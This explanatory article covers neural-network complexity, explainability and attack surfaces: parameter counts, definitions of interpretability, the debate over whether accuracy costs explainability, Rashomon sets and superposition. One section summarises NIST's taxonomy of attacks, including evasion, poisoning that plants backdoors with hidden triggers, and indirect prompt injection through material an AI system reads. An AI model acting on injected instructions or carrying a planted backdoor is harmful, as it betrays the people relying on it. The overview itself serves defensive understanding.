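# Model complexity, explainability and the attack surface of neural networks

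## What do complexity, explainability and attack surface mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Networks recognise faces, score loan applications and write software. Developers have made them steadily larger because larger networks can usually do more, but often nobody, including the developers, can explain why a large network gave a particular answer. Complexity is how large and flexible a network is, explainability is how well a person can account for its outputs, and its attack surface is the set of points where an adversary could attack it. Researchers disagree about how the three are related. Many think that making a model more accurate makes it less explainable, though some dispute this. Security agencies advise developers to consider explainability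 when they choose a model.

### What a network computes

A network takes in a list of numbers: the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say, or five facts about someone who wants a loan. The numbers pass through layers of neurons, which are small units of arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds one further number called a bias, and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule turns any negative total into zero. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b then computes

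a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

and the result, a, is its activation. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the model's answer. Training adjusts the weights and biases, little by little, to reduce the error on example data. Together they are the network's parameters (engineers often just say "the weights"). They normally stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input.

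Suppose a lender wants to predict who will fail to repay, using five numbers: missed payments in the past year, other loans outstanding, credit applications in the past year, years in the present job and years as a customer. The lender could use a points score, a type of model that Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines as a linear model with few terms and whole-number weights. For example, it might add 3 points for each missed payment, 2 for each other loan and 1 for each credit application, then subtract 1 for each year in the job and 1 for each year as a customer. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 4. The entire model consists of six numbers, the five point values and the cut-off.

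The other option is a small network with two layers of 100 neurons between the five inputs and a single output. It is fully connected, meaning every neuron receives every number from the previous layer.

| Step | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five inputs to first layer | 5 × 100 = 500 | 100 | 600 |
| First layer to second layer | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| Second layer to output | 100 × 1 = 100 | 1 | 101 |
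| Whole network | 10,600 | 201 | 10,801 |

This is tiny by current standards. The model page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model that handles text and images, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 260 million times as many.

Parameter count is the usual measure of complexity because it is easy to state, but it can mislead. If the zeroing rule were removed from the lender's network, every layer would compute only weighted sums. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so all 10,801 parameters could do no more than five weights and one bias. The parameter count would be the same, but the network would have lost capacity, the range of functions it can represent. Lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur give the standard definition of capacity, the "ability to fit a wide variety of functions", and warn that a model with a lot of it can overfit, matching its training examples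 closely and doing worse on new ones.

Capacity in this sense is hard to measure. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured something narrower, the amount of information a model can store. They trained transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, on random strings. Random data contain no pattern to learn, so a model must have memorised whatever it retains. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters held around 25 million bits, or roughly three megabytes. For networks of this family, storage grows roughly in proportion to parameter count.

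A model's size is an imperfect guide to its skill. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, points to evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard benchmarks. Recall of obscure facts depends more closely on size, because a model has to store such facts and cannot work them out. Across 93 models of known size, Li found that scores on these facts rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count.

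### What a reviewer can learn by reading

Explainability is the extent to which a person can get a true and usable account of why a model produced an output. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can follow the model's internal workings. Many authors use the words interchangeably or swap their meanings. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the literature and found no agreed meaning for "interpretability", and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined.

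The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes explainability from interpretability in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework it is now revising. Explainability concerns the mechanism, or how the system reached a decision. Interpretability concerns what the output means given the system's purpose, or why the system made the decision and what that means to the user. For a refused applicant, the first would be an account of the calculation. The second might be that the score signals a high risk of default, mainly because of missed payments. Academic usage is nearly the reverse. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz see an emerging consensus that interpretability depends on properties of the model itself. Anyone comparing a government document with a research paper therefore has to check how each one uses the terms.

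Lipton replaced the vague word with narrower properties, and two of them matter most. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has a meaning that a person can state.

The points score passes both tests. An applicant with one missed payment, two other loans, one credit application, three years in the job and no history with the lender scores 3 + 4 + 1 − 3 − 0 = 5, and the lender refuses. A reviewer can also establish that a missed payment will never help any future applicant and that no combination of inputs gets special treatment. The reviewer would also notice that the deduction for long employment has no cap, a design flaw that lets thirty years in one job cancel out ten missed payments.

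Even here, reading the model cannot show whether a missed payment should count for 3 points, which depends on facts about borrowers. Lipton adds that the weights in a linear model can be fragile. For example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

The network does much worse. Working out one applicant's result by hand takes 10,600 multiplications, or about 29 hours at ten seconds each, and doesn't show the reviewer the reason for the result. Decomposability is the bigger problem. The weight between "missed payments" and the 41st neuron of the first layer, for example, means nothing by itself. Its effect depends on whether that neuron's total is above zero for this applicant, and then on how 100 further neurons process the result. There are 10,000 routes from that one input to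 the output. A reviewer could confirm from the parameter file that the network takes only five inputs, but could confirm little else. Reading the file would not rule out a narrow range of values in which an extra missed payment improves an applicant's chances, or an odd combination of inputs that always wins approval.

Testing can fill part of the gap. If all five inputs were yes-or-no answers, there would be only 32 possible combinations, and the reviewer could test every one without looking at the weights. With incomes, images or pages of text, there are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

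How readable a model is depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton points out that a very deep decision tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Explanations produced afterwards

The points score is an inherently interpretable model, which means it is simple enough to read directly and serves as its own explanation. Rudin's examples include a list of three if-then rules that predicts re-arrest from age, sex and number of past offences. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain an existing model, usually one that nobody can read.

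A common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its influence on the output. For the lender's points score, this is easy and exact. The refused applicant's 5 consists of 3 from the missed payment, 4 from the loans, 1 from the credit application and −3 from the job. For a network, one common approach is to calculate how much the output would change if each input changed very slightly. For an image, this produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most by that measure. Lipton warns that such a map is local, and that moving a single pixel may yield a very different one.

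An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes. Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can have perfect fidelity, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong has little reason to trust the rest.

Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs may misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the model's predictions fairly well and still be false. NIST's draft principles for explainable AI require an explanation to correctly reflect the process behind the output, according to *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a summary from the law firm Wiley.

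### Ways in for an attacker

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and an attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit one. NIST's glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter the system, affect it or extract data from it. For the lender, these would include the application form, the past loan records used in training, the stored parameter file and the service that returns decisions. Some of these exist in any software, but the training records and the way a model responds to unusual inputs are particular to machine learning.

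NIST's current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on predictive models into three main classes, including evasion and poisoning. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and it may look no different from the original to a person. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training, either by corrupting the training examples (data poisoning) or by tampering with the model's parameters (model poisoning). Both kinds of poisoning can leave a backdoor, or trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

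Privacy attacks obtain information that the owner meant to keep private. They may target the training data, for instance to learn whether it included a particular person's record, or the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction, the theft of details about a model's design or parameters, as a privacy attack rather than a separate class. For generative systems such as chatbots, their list again includes poisoning, along with direct prompting, where the user's own text is the attack, and indirect prompt injection, where the attack is in material that the system reads, such as a web page.

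The taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as a defect that makes a network misjudge honest applicants. The same defect may become a vulnerability once someone learns to trigger it.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and may only be able to send queries and see the answers. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, such as someone who has the weights but has never seen the training data. In practice, the weights matter a great deal because an attacker who has them can calculate exactly how the output responds to any change in the input, rather than having to infer it from the answers.

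### Opacity and secrecy

Rudin distinguishes two reasons people call a model a "black box": it may be too complicated for anyone to understand (opacity), or its owner may not let outsiders see it (secrecy).

COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, is secret. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin judges from its documentation that it would be interpretable if the company published it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, is public but not interpretable. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that anyone could download and run the weights. A person reading one parameter per second would need nearly 89,000 years to read them all, and would understand the model no better than the reviewer understood the lender's network.

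The leading closed models are both opaque and secret. Their developers do not disclose even parameter counts, and Li's method for estimating these counts from outside is uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction.

Secrecy and opacity have different remedies and affect different people. An owner can quickly end secrecy by publishing the weights, which helps both outside reviewers and attackers. Opacity also affects the developers, who can inspect every parameter they trained and still be unable to say what the network will do with an input they have not tried.

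## Does a more accurate model have to be harder to explain?

If the lender's points score predicted defaults as well as the network did, the lender would have no reason to accept a model that nobody can read. Many researchers assume that a points score can't predict as well as a network, and that accuracy comes at the expense of explainability. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) gives a careful version of the claim, which is that for some real-world tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable, and vice versa.

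People mean different things by a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Some mean that on every task, the more accurate of any two models is always harder to explain. Others mean a tendency among families of models, such as that deep networks usually predict better than decision trees and are usually harder to follow. Crook and colleagues consider how much accuracy a developer would lose on a given task by insisting on a readable model. That loss could be zero for loan applications and large for photographs. A single counterexample refutes the universal claim, but researchers need measurements to establish the general tendency or the loss on a given task.

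Logic alone does not show that a more accurate model must be harder to explain. With the right weights, the lender's network could reproduce any points score, so the best possible network is at least as accurate as the best points score. But it may be no more accurate, and training may not find it. With limited data, the network may also overfit and do worse on new applicants. Grote and Buchholz know of no proof of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness conflict. A proof would need an exact definition of interpretability, which the field lacks.

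### From Breiman to DARPA

The classic statement of the claim that more accurate models are harder to explain comes from a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, which Rudin (2025) quotes at length in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Breiman contrasted statisticians, who fitted simple models meant to represent how the data arose, with machine-learning researchers, who would accept complicated models to get accurate predictions. He called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, and wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

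Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), disagreed with Breiman at the time. On one of his datasets, every scorecard using 27 to 36 facts about the applicant did equally well on test data. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a research programme on explainable AI, using a chart that placed types of model along a smooth curve, with accuracy falling as explainability rose. Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

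The B that Breiman gave decision trees for prediction has the same problem. He was grading trees built by CART, the 1984 algorithm he had helped create. CART builds a tree by rules of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall, so when it fails to find an accurate small tree, one may still exist. Rudin reports that newer algorithms can find one within seconds or minutes, even on large datasets.

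### Rudin's objection

In a 2018 paper, Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She reports that deep networks and much simpler models often perform about equally well on tables of data whose columns have plain meanings, such as age or number of missed payments, once someone has prepared the columns sensibly. COMPAS, which predicts re-arrest using a secret method, had error rates similar to those of a three-rule list on data from Broward County, Florida.

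Rudin then argues that benchmarks understate the value of a readable model because their datasets are fixed. In practice, analysts can correct their data, and a model they can follow helps them see what is wrong. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records going back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were sparse.

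In response to the possible defense that black-box networks find hidden patterns, Rudin argues that a well-designed readable model might also find any pattern strong enough to improve a network's predictions. This is the weakest premise as it stands, since a readable model may not find the pattern in a particular task. She supports it with a separate argument about how many good models a dataset allows.

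Rudin's remaining premise is that an imperfect post-hoc explanation does not make a black box as trustworthy as a readable model. She concludes that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should make a serious attempt at a readable model first. She accepts that this takes more expertise and computation, and that some high-stakes task might require a black box, though she had not met one. She suggests that governments could ban black boxes from certain decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least make sellers report how well readable models perform.

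### A sum of curves

By "simple", Rudin means more than straight-line formulas and points scores. Her main example of something more flexible is the generalized additive model, or GAM. It computes

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where b is a constant and each f is a curve that depends on a single input. Training sets the shapes of the curves. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

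The lender's GAM would have five curves, and a reviewer could print them all on one page. To find out how much three years in a job counts, the reviewer reads off the height of the job curve at three. With invented but plausible curves, the applicant whom the points score refused might come out like this:

| Input | Applicant's value | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.0 |
| Missed payments | 1 | +0.9 |
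| Other loans | 2 | +0.7 |
| Credit applications | 1 | +0.2 |
| Years in job | 3 | −0.4 |
| Years as customer | 0 | +0.1 |
| Total | | −0.5 |

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the total into a default probability of about 38%. The rows are a complete and exact explanation of that prediction.

Curves can also fix the points score's uncapped deduction for long employment, because a curve for years in a job can fall for the first few years and then go flat. Rudin similarly argues that the predicted risk of re-arrest should fall with age and then level off.

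A GAM in this basic form cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a new credit application might be a bad sign only for someone who has already missed payments. Developers can add a term for a chosen pair of inputs and plot it as a heat map, but each added term makes the model take longer to read, and terms with three or more inputs are hard to plot. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), GAMs remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data, particularly small ones, but perform worse where complicated interactions dominate.

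### When many models are equally good

Breiman himself noticed that a dataset often allows many different models of about the same accuracy. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

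Here F is the class of models being considered, L(f) is a model's average loss (a measure of its error) on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is a small margin that the analyst chooses. If the best model has a loss of 0.27 and the margin is 0.01, the set contains every model in F with a loss of 0.28 or less. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that is in the set.

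FICO released a dataset for a 2018 competition that illustrates the effect. It has 23 facts from people's credit histories, and the task is to predict who will default. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they did not expect a readable model to be accurate enough. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, list the average accuracy of several models over ten test splits:

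| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees, averaged) | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (many trees, added up) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression (a linear model) | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

Each figure varies by about two percentage points between splits, so most of the differences mean little. The additive risk model, a relative of the GAM, is interpretable. A GAM using only 11 of the inputs reached 72.3% after about three seconds of training, and a decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%. These results show that the trade-off between accuracy and explainability does not always hold.

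The models also relied on different inputs. When the researchers scrambled a measure of how heavily people were using their revolving credit, the logistic regression's loss rose by 23%, while the additive model's loss did not change. An explanation of one accurate model may therefore be wrong about another that is just as accurate.

A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Models can be represented as points, with models that behave alike close together. If every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, then any ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set must contain a simple model, because one lies within δ of the ball's centre. If four such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models, all nearly as accurate as the best complex one.

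The size of the Rashomon set matters a great deal. Semenova and colleagues work through an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are in the Rashomon set, a sample of 526 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If only 0.01% are, a sample of that size will include none of them about 95% of the time.

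Noise is one cause of large sets of good models. A problem is noisy if the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, as when two applicants have identical records and only one repays. Rudin and colleagues describe how noise makes a model's measured loss vary more between samples of data, which makes overfitting more likely. An analyst who notices the overfitting switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models are good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) measured that share on 19 datasets and found that it fell clearly as decision trees and linear models became more complex.

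The argument can fail if the set of accurate models is small, which is more likely when outcomes have little noise, as in recognizing objects in photographs. It can also fail if no simple model closely approximates the good complex ones, because then even a large set may not include a simple model.

### What the argument leaves open

Crook and colleagues think Rudin's account has important insights but is incomplete. They object that she had not justified either of its assumptions, that Rashomon sets are usually large and that large ones contain simple models. This objection is slightly overstated, because Semenova and colleagues had already shown that large sets contain simple models under stated conditions. The work connecting noise to large sets came out in October 2023, three months after the objection. Neither result covers every domain, so the objection still stands for tasks with little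 noise.

They also point out that a decision tree may have to grow too large to read before it matches a network's accuracy. Even if a good small tree exists, it may be hard to find, because finding the best tree is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

For these reasons, Crook and colleagues add time to the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. With a fixed amount of time, a developer may have to give up some of one for the other, but extra time may improve both. They want comparisons to allow equal time for each kind of model. If one team may spend months refining the inputs to a readable model, another team should have months to analyse and explain a network.

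Rudin now states the limits of the claim more explicitly. In 2025 she wrote that the trade-off does not exist when outcomes are noisy, provided that "simple" includes GAMs and well-optimised trees. She also wrote that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language. In April 2026 she gave a keynote to INFORMS, a professional society for analytics. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) reports her message that institutions cannot justify using black boxes by default where outcomes are uncertain and readable models perform as well. Crook and colleagues would have little reason to disagree about loans and re-arrest, since they too think that high stakes justify the extra work.

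### Comparisons on tables of data

Evidence that simple models do well predates this debate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand, from over 15 years earlier, that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The remaining gap could still matter to a lender or a hospital.

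Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They tuned each method extensively and tested every model on data held back from its training, which took 68,500 model runs. They found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability, though a black box could still perform best on some of the datasets.

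INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* summarises a study of nearly 100 classification datasets, carried out with Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp. On almost 70% of the datasets, a more explainable model could replace the black box without any loss of accuracy. On the rest, the more explainable model was less accurate. A developer has to build both kinds of model to find out which group a task belongs to.

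*Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe, 2024) found a trade-off, but mainly among models that are already interpretable. The researchers predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from data such as the weather and public holidays. They ranked the models from most to least interpretable, first by type and then by number of parameters, and compared the ranking with accuracy on new data. Among interpretable models, the less interpretable ones tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (zero would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match). Among black boxes, the correlation was −0.05. With only carefully tuned models included, the figures were 0.38 and 0.20, so poor tuning may explain part of the difference between the two groups. The study is also limited because its ranking of model types rests on judgement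 and it covers only bicycle traffic in four cities.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* provides similar evidence from a much wider range of data. It compares sixteen interpretable methods, but no black boxes, on 216 datasets. On the 137 datasets that involved predicting a quantity, explainable boosting machines, a type of GAM, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, performed best. Linear models ranked near the bottom. On the 79 yes-or-no tasks, the methods' results overlapped too much to produce a stable ranking. Replacing straight lines with curves therefore often improves accuracy, at least when predicting quantities, but Kruschel and colleagues' results suggest that going further to a black box often adds little.

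The same study describes an "interpretability tax" in training time. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took about a hundred times as long as the standard method, but its trees were considerably smaller and nearly as accurate. The extra time is easily manageable for datasets of this size, since the final training of each model was limited to 300 seconds on one processor core.

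### Which models do people understand?

All these comparisons rest on an assumption about which kinds of model are explainable. Bell and colleagues tested that assumption in 2022, in one of several user studies that Grote and Buchholz discuss. In two public-policy settings, they measured how well people could predict a model's output or identify its most important input, and how well they felt they understood the model. They found that black boxes could be as explainable as the supposedly interpretable models, possibly because more information about a model can confuse its users.

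Other experiments have also produced unfavorable results for simple models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that participants could follow a simple model's predictions more easily but made no better decisions with it and could not correct its mistakes. Kaur and colleagues found in 2024 that people using interpretable models became overconfident, even when the output was obviously wrong.

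Grote and Buchholz advise caution about these results. The participants were mostly students or online workers with little incentive to do well, and they had never used the models before. A quick reaction to a prediction also differs from an audit. A specialist with time, like the lender's reviewer, can check a points score thoroughly whether or not a typical user finds it clear. Still, Bell and colleagues' result is a good reason not to infer a model's explainability from its type, as DARPA did in its chart.

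### Images and language

Nearly all of this evidence concerns tables, where each column has a meaning of its own, unlike a single pixel in a photograph. A GAM for photographs would need a separate curve for the brightness of each pixel, but the same pixel may be part of a dog in one picture and a sofa in the next. Recognising a dog depends on how thousands of pixels combine, and a sum of separate curves leaves out interactions on that scale. INSEAD Knowledge acknowledges that a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for images, audio and generative AI.

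*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) is more optimistic and lists vision networks that became more interpretable without losing accuracy. These are still deep networks. Some of their parts are designed for people to follow, but nobody could read a whole network from start to finish like a points score. Grote and Buchholz observe that calling these networks interpretable changes the meaning of the word.

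Rudin gave a more recent example in the 2026 keynote, a widely used black box that predicts breast cancer risk years ahead from mammograms. INFORMS reports that her team found it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, which nobody had previously recognised as a predictive sign. They replaced opaque parts of the model with explicit comparisons of the two sides, and the much simpler result performed nearly as well. This fits the Rashomon argument, because who will develop cancer years later is uncertain even though the input is an image. The black box also helped researchers find a pattern that a simpler model could then use.

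Even where a more accurate model is harder to explain, the choice between accuracy and explainability may be easy. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, uses a large, opaque network. Grote and Buchholz argue that accuracy clearly comes first here, since scientists are far from understanding how proteins fold and can check the predictions by experiment.

Language is the hardest case for the claim that noise makes simple models sufficient. Rudin classes language as a non-noisy problem, but predicting the next word is noisy by her own definition, because the words so far in a sentence rarely determine the next one. Large networks are nevertheless far ahead of simpler models. The more likely explanation is that the other condition fails, and no simple class of models comes close to what these networks compute. Crook and colleagues note that decades of work with hand-made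 features and simpler methods never achieved adequate results on language, while networks learned to write coherent text as developers added parameters. They suggest that the added parameters let the networks learn dependencies that the task requires but that are too subtle and complex to state simply. If they are right, there may be no language model short enough for a person to read.

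## Why are larger networks harder to explain?

A large system can still be explainable. Engineers can maintain computer programs with millions of lines because each part does a job that someone can state. An engineer changing how a word processor prints, for example, can ignore the code that checks spelling. But nobody designs the individual parts of a trained network, and training rewards only accurate outputs, so the parts need not divide up the work in a way that a person can follow.

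Researchers attribute the difficulty to the number of parts in a network, features that spread over many neurons, interactions between features, and the amount of computation it can take to find an explanation. Some of these problems clearly get worse as a network grows, but the evidence for others is mixed. Since October 2026, several interpretability researchers have argued that large networks are much easier to interpret than the field had assumed.

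### The number of parts

As a network gets larger, the number of paths through it can grow much faster than the number of parameters. Adding a third layer of 100 neurons to the lender's network would nearly double the parameter count, from 10,801 to 20,901, but it would raise the number of paths from "missed payments" to the output from 10,000 to a million.

Nobody can keep a million routes in mind, so an explanation has to proceed piece by piece. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the property that makes this possible decomposability, and defines it more specifically than Lipton does. A network's activations are decomposable if a person can describe them as a collection of features, each with a meaning that does not depend on the values of the others. A reviewer could then reason about the network "without fitting the whole thing in [their] heads".

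A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the language of a text or the presence of a wheel in a photograph. Elhage and colleagues found the term hard to define precisely. If any function of the input counts, a meaningless blend of "cat" and "car" is a feature. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes properties people haven't yet discovered, such as an unknown chemical structure that AlphaFold might rely on. They loosely defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. By that definition, a larger network ought to be easier to explain, since more of its features would have their own neurons.

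Elhage and colleagues treat the activations of a layer with d neurons as a point in d-dimensional space, and each feature as a direction in that space. If features with directions w₁, w₂, … are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the layer's activations are the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …. When each direction lines up with a different neuron, a reviewer can read the features off one neuron at a time.

### Superposition

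Some neurons line up with a single feature, but Elhage and colleagues thought this was rare in large language models. Many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. Building on a reason suggested in earlier papers, Elhage and colleagues developed the theory that a network with more features to represent than neurons can store them along overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition.

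Two features do not interfere if their directions are perpendicular. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is zero when they are perpendicular. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but if small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions it can hold grows exponentially with d.

A random construction gives a sense of the scale. Build each direction from d coordinates of size 1/√d, and choose the sign of each coordinate by tossing a coin. The overlap between two such directions is a sum of d small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the chance of an overlap larger than ε in size at no more than 2e^(−dε²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is less than N²e^(−dε²/2).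 That is no more than one if

N ≤ e^(dε²/4)

and so some set of N directions must have no such pairs at all. With 10,000 neurons and overlaps of at most 0.1, which means angles between about 84 and 96 degrees, N can be e^25, or about 72 billion. Doubling the number of neurons squares that figure. With only 100 neurons the formula guarantees nothing useful, so packing on this scale requires wide layers.

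Elhage and colleagues studied how networks use this room with a toy model that squeezes a list of features through a smaller number of neurons and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx, y = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the strengths of the features, and each column of W is one feature's direction. The vector h holds the neurons' activations, and y holds the recovered feature strengths. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far the activations point along each feature's direction. Training adjusts W and the biases b to bring y as close to x as possible.

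The smallest interesting case has three features and two neurons. Two neurons give a flat plane, and the best way to spread three directions over a plane is to set them 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of these overlap by −0.5. With the biases at zero, the model recovers the following:

| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Readings before zeroing | Recovered features |
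|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the overlaps produce only negative readings for the other two. Setting negative values to zero removes these readings, so the recovery is perfect. When two features are present, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5. When all three are present, they cancel completely, and the activations are the same as with no features.

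The neurons would be confusing to examine one at a time. The first neuron has an activation of 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, so it responds to all three. Neither neuron has a meaning that a person could state, even though each feature has a definite direction.

Whether this arrangement is worth its errors depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present, at full strength, in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. If the model gave two features their own neurons and dropped the third, the squared error would be 1 whenever the third feature appeared, or 0.01 on average. The triangle's average squared error is about 0.00015, roughly 66 times smaller. If each feature were present half the time, the triangle would do worse: its average squared error would be 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the two dedicated neurons.

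Elhage and colleagues also found that a model learned to store more features when each one appeared less often. They trained a model with two neurons on five features of varying importance. When features were usually present, the model stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it was "very unclear" how far these results carried over to real networks.

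Superposition explains why a network can be hard to read, but it doesn't straightforwardly explain why a larger network should be harder, because it results from a shortage of neurons. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same toy model with equally important features, notes that the feature directions can all be perpendicular as long as the model represents no more features than it has neurons. A large enough network would therefore not need superposition to represent a fixed set of features.

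The set of features a network represents may change as the network grows. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in toy models with 1,000 possible features, each feature was either well represented or almost entirely missing, and frequent features were better represented. A wider model might therefore use its extra neurons for rare features that a narrower one left out, and still have as many features per neuron. The amount of superposition depended not only on size but also on weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero.

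### Interactions between features

In a network, unlike in a generalized additive model, the effect of one input depends on the others. Each first-layer neuron in the lender's network makes a flat cut through the five-dimensional space of possible applicants and is active on one side and zero on the other. Ten such cuts can divide the space into at most 638 regions, while a hundred can divide it into at most 79,375,496, over 100,000 times as many. The first layer applies a different linear formula in each region, and the second layer divides the regions further. A trained network may have far fewer regions that matter.

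This problem remains when a reviewer works with features instead of raw inputs. Ten thousand features form about 50 million pairs, and 100,000 features form about 5 billion. The features in most pairs are probably unrelated, so a reviewer would want to find the few real connections.

Superposition also makes the connections between features harder to interpret, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. In a transformer, the layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Researchers can calculate the strength of the connection from one feature to another through the stream, called a virtual weight. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features, so the features' directions overlap, and two unrelated features may have a large virtual weight between them.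 In the triangle, any later neuron that reads the second feature also picks up −0.5 of the first, whether or not the two have any real connection.

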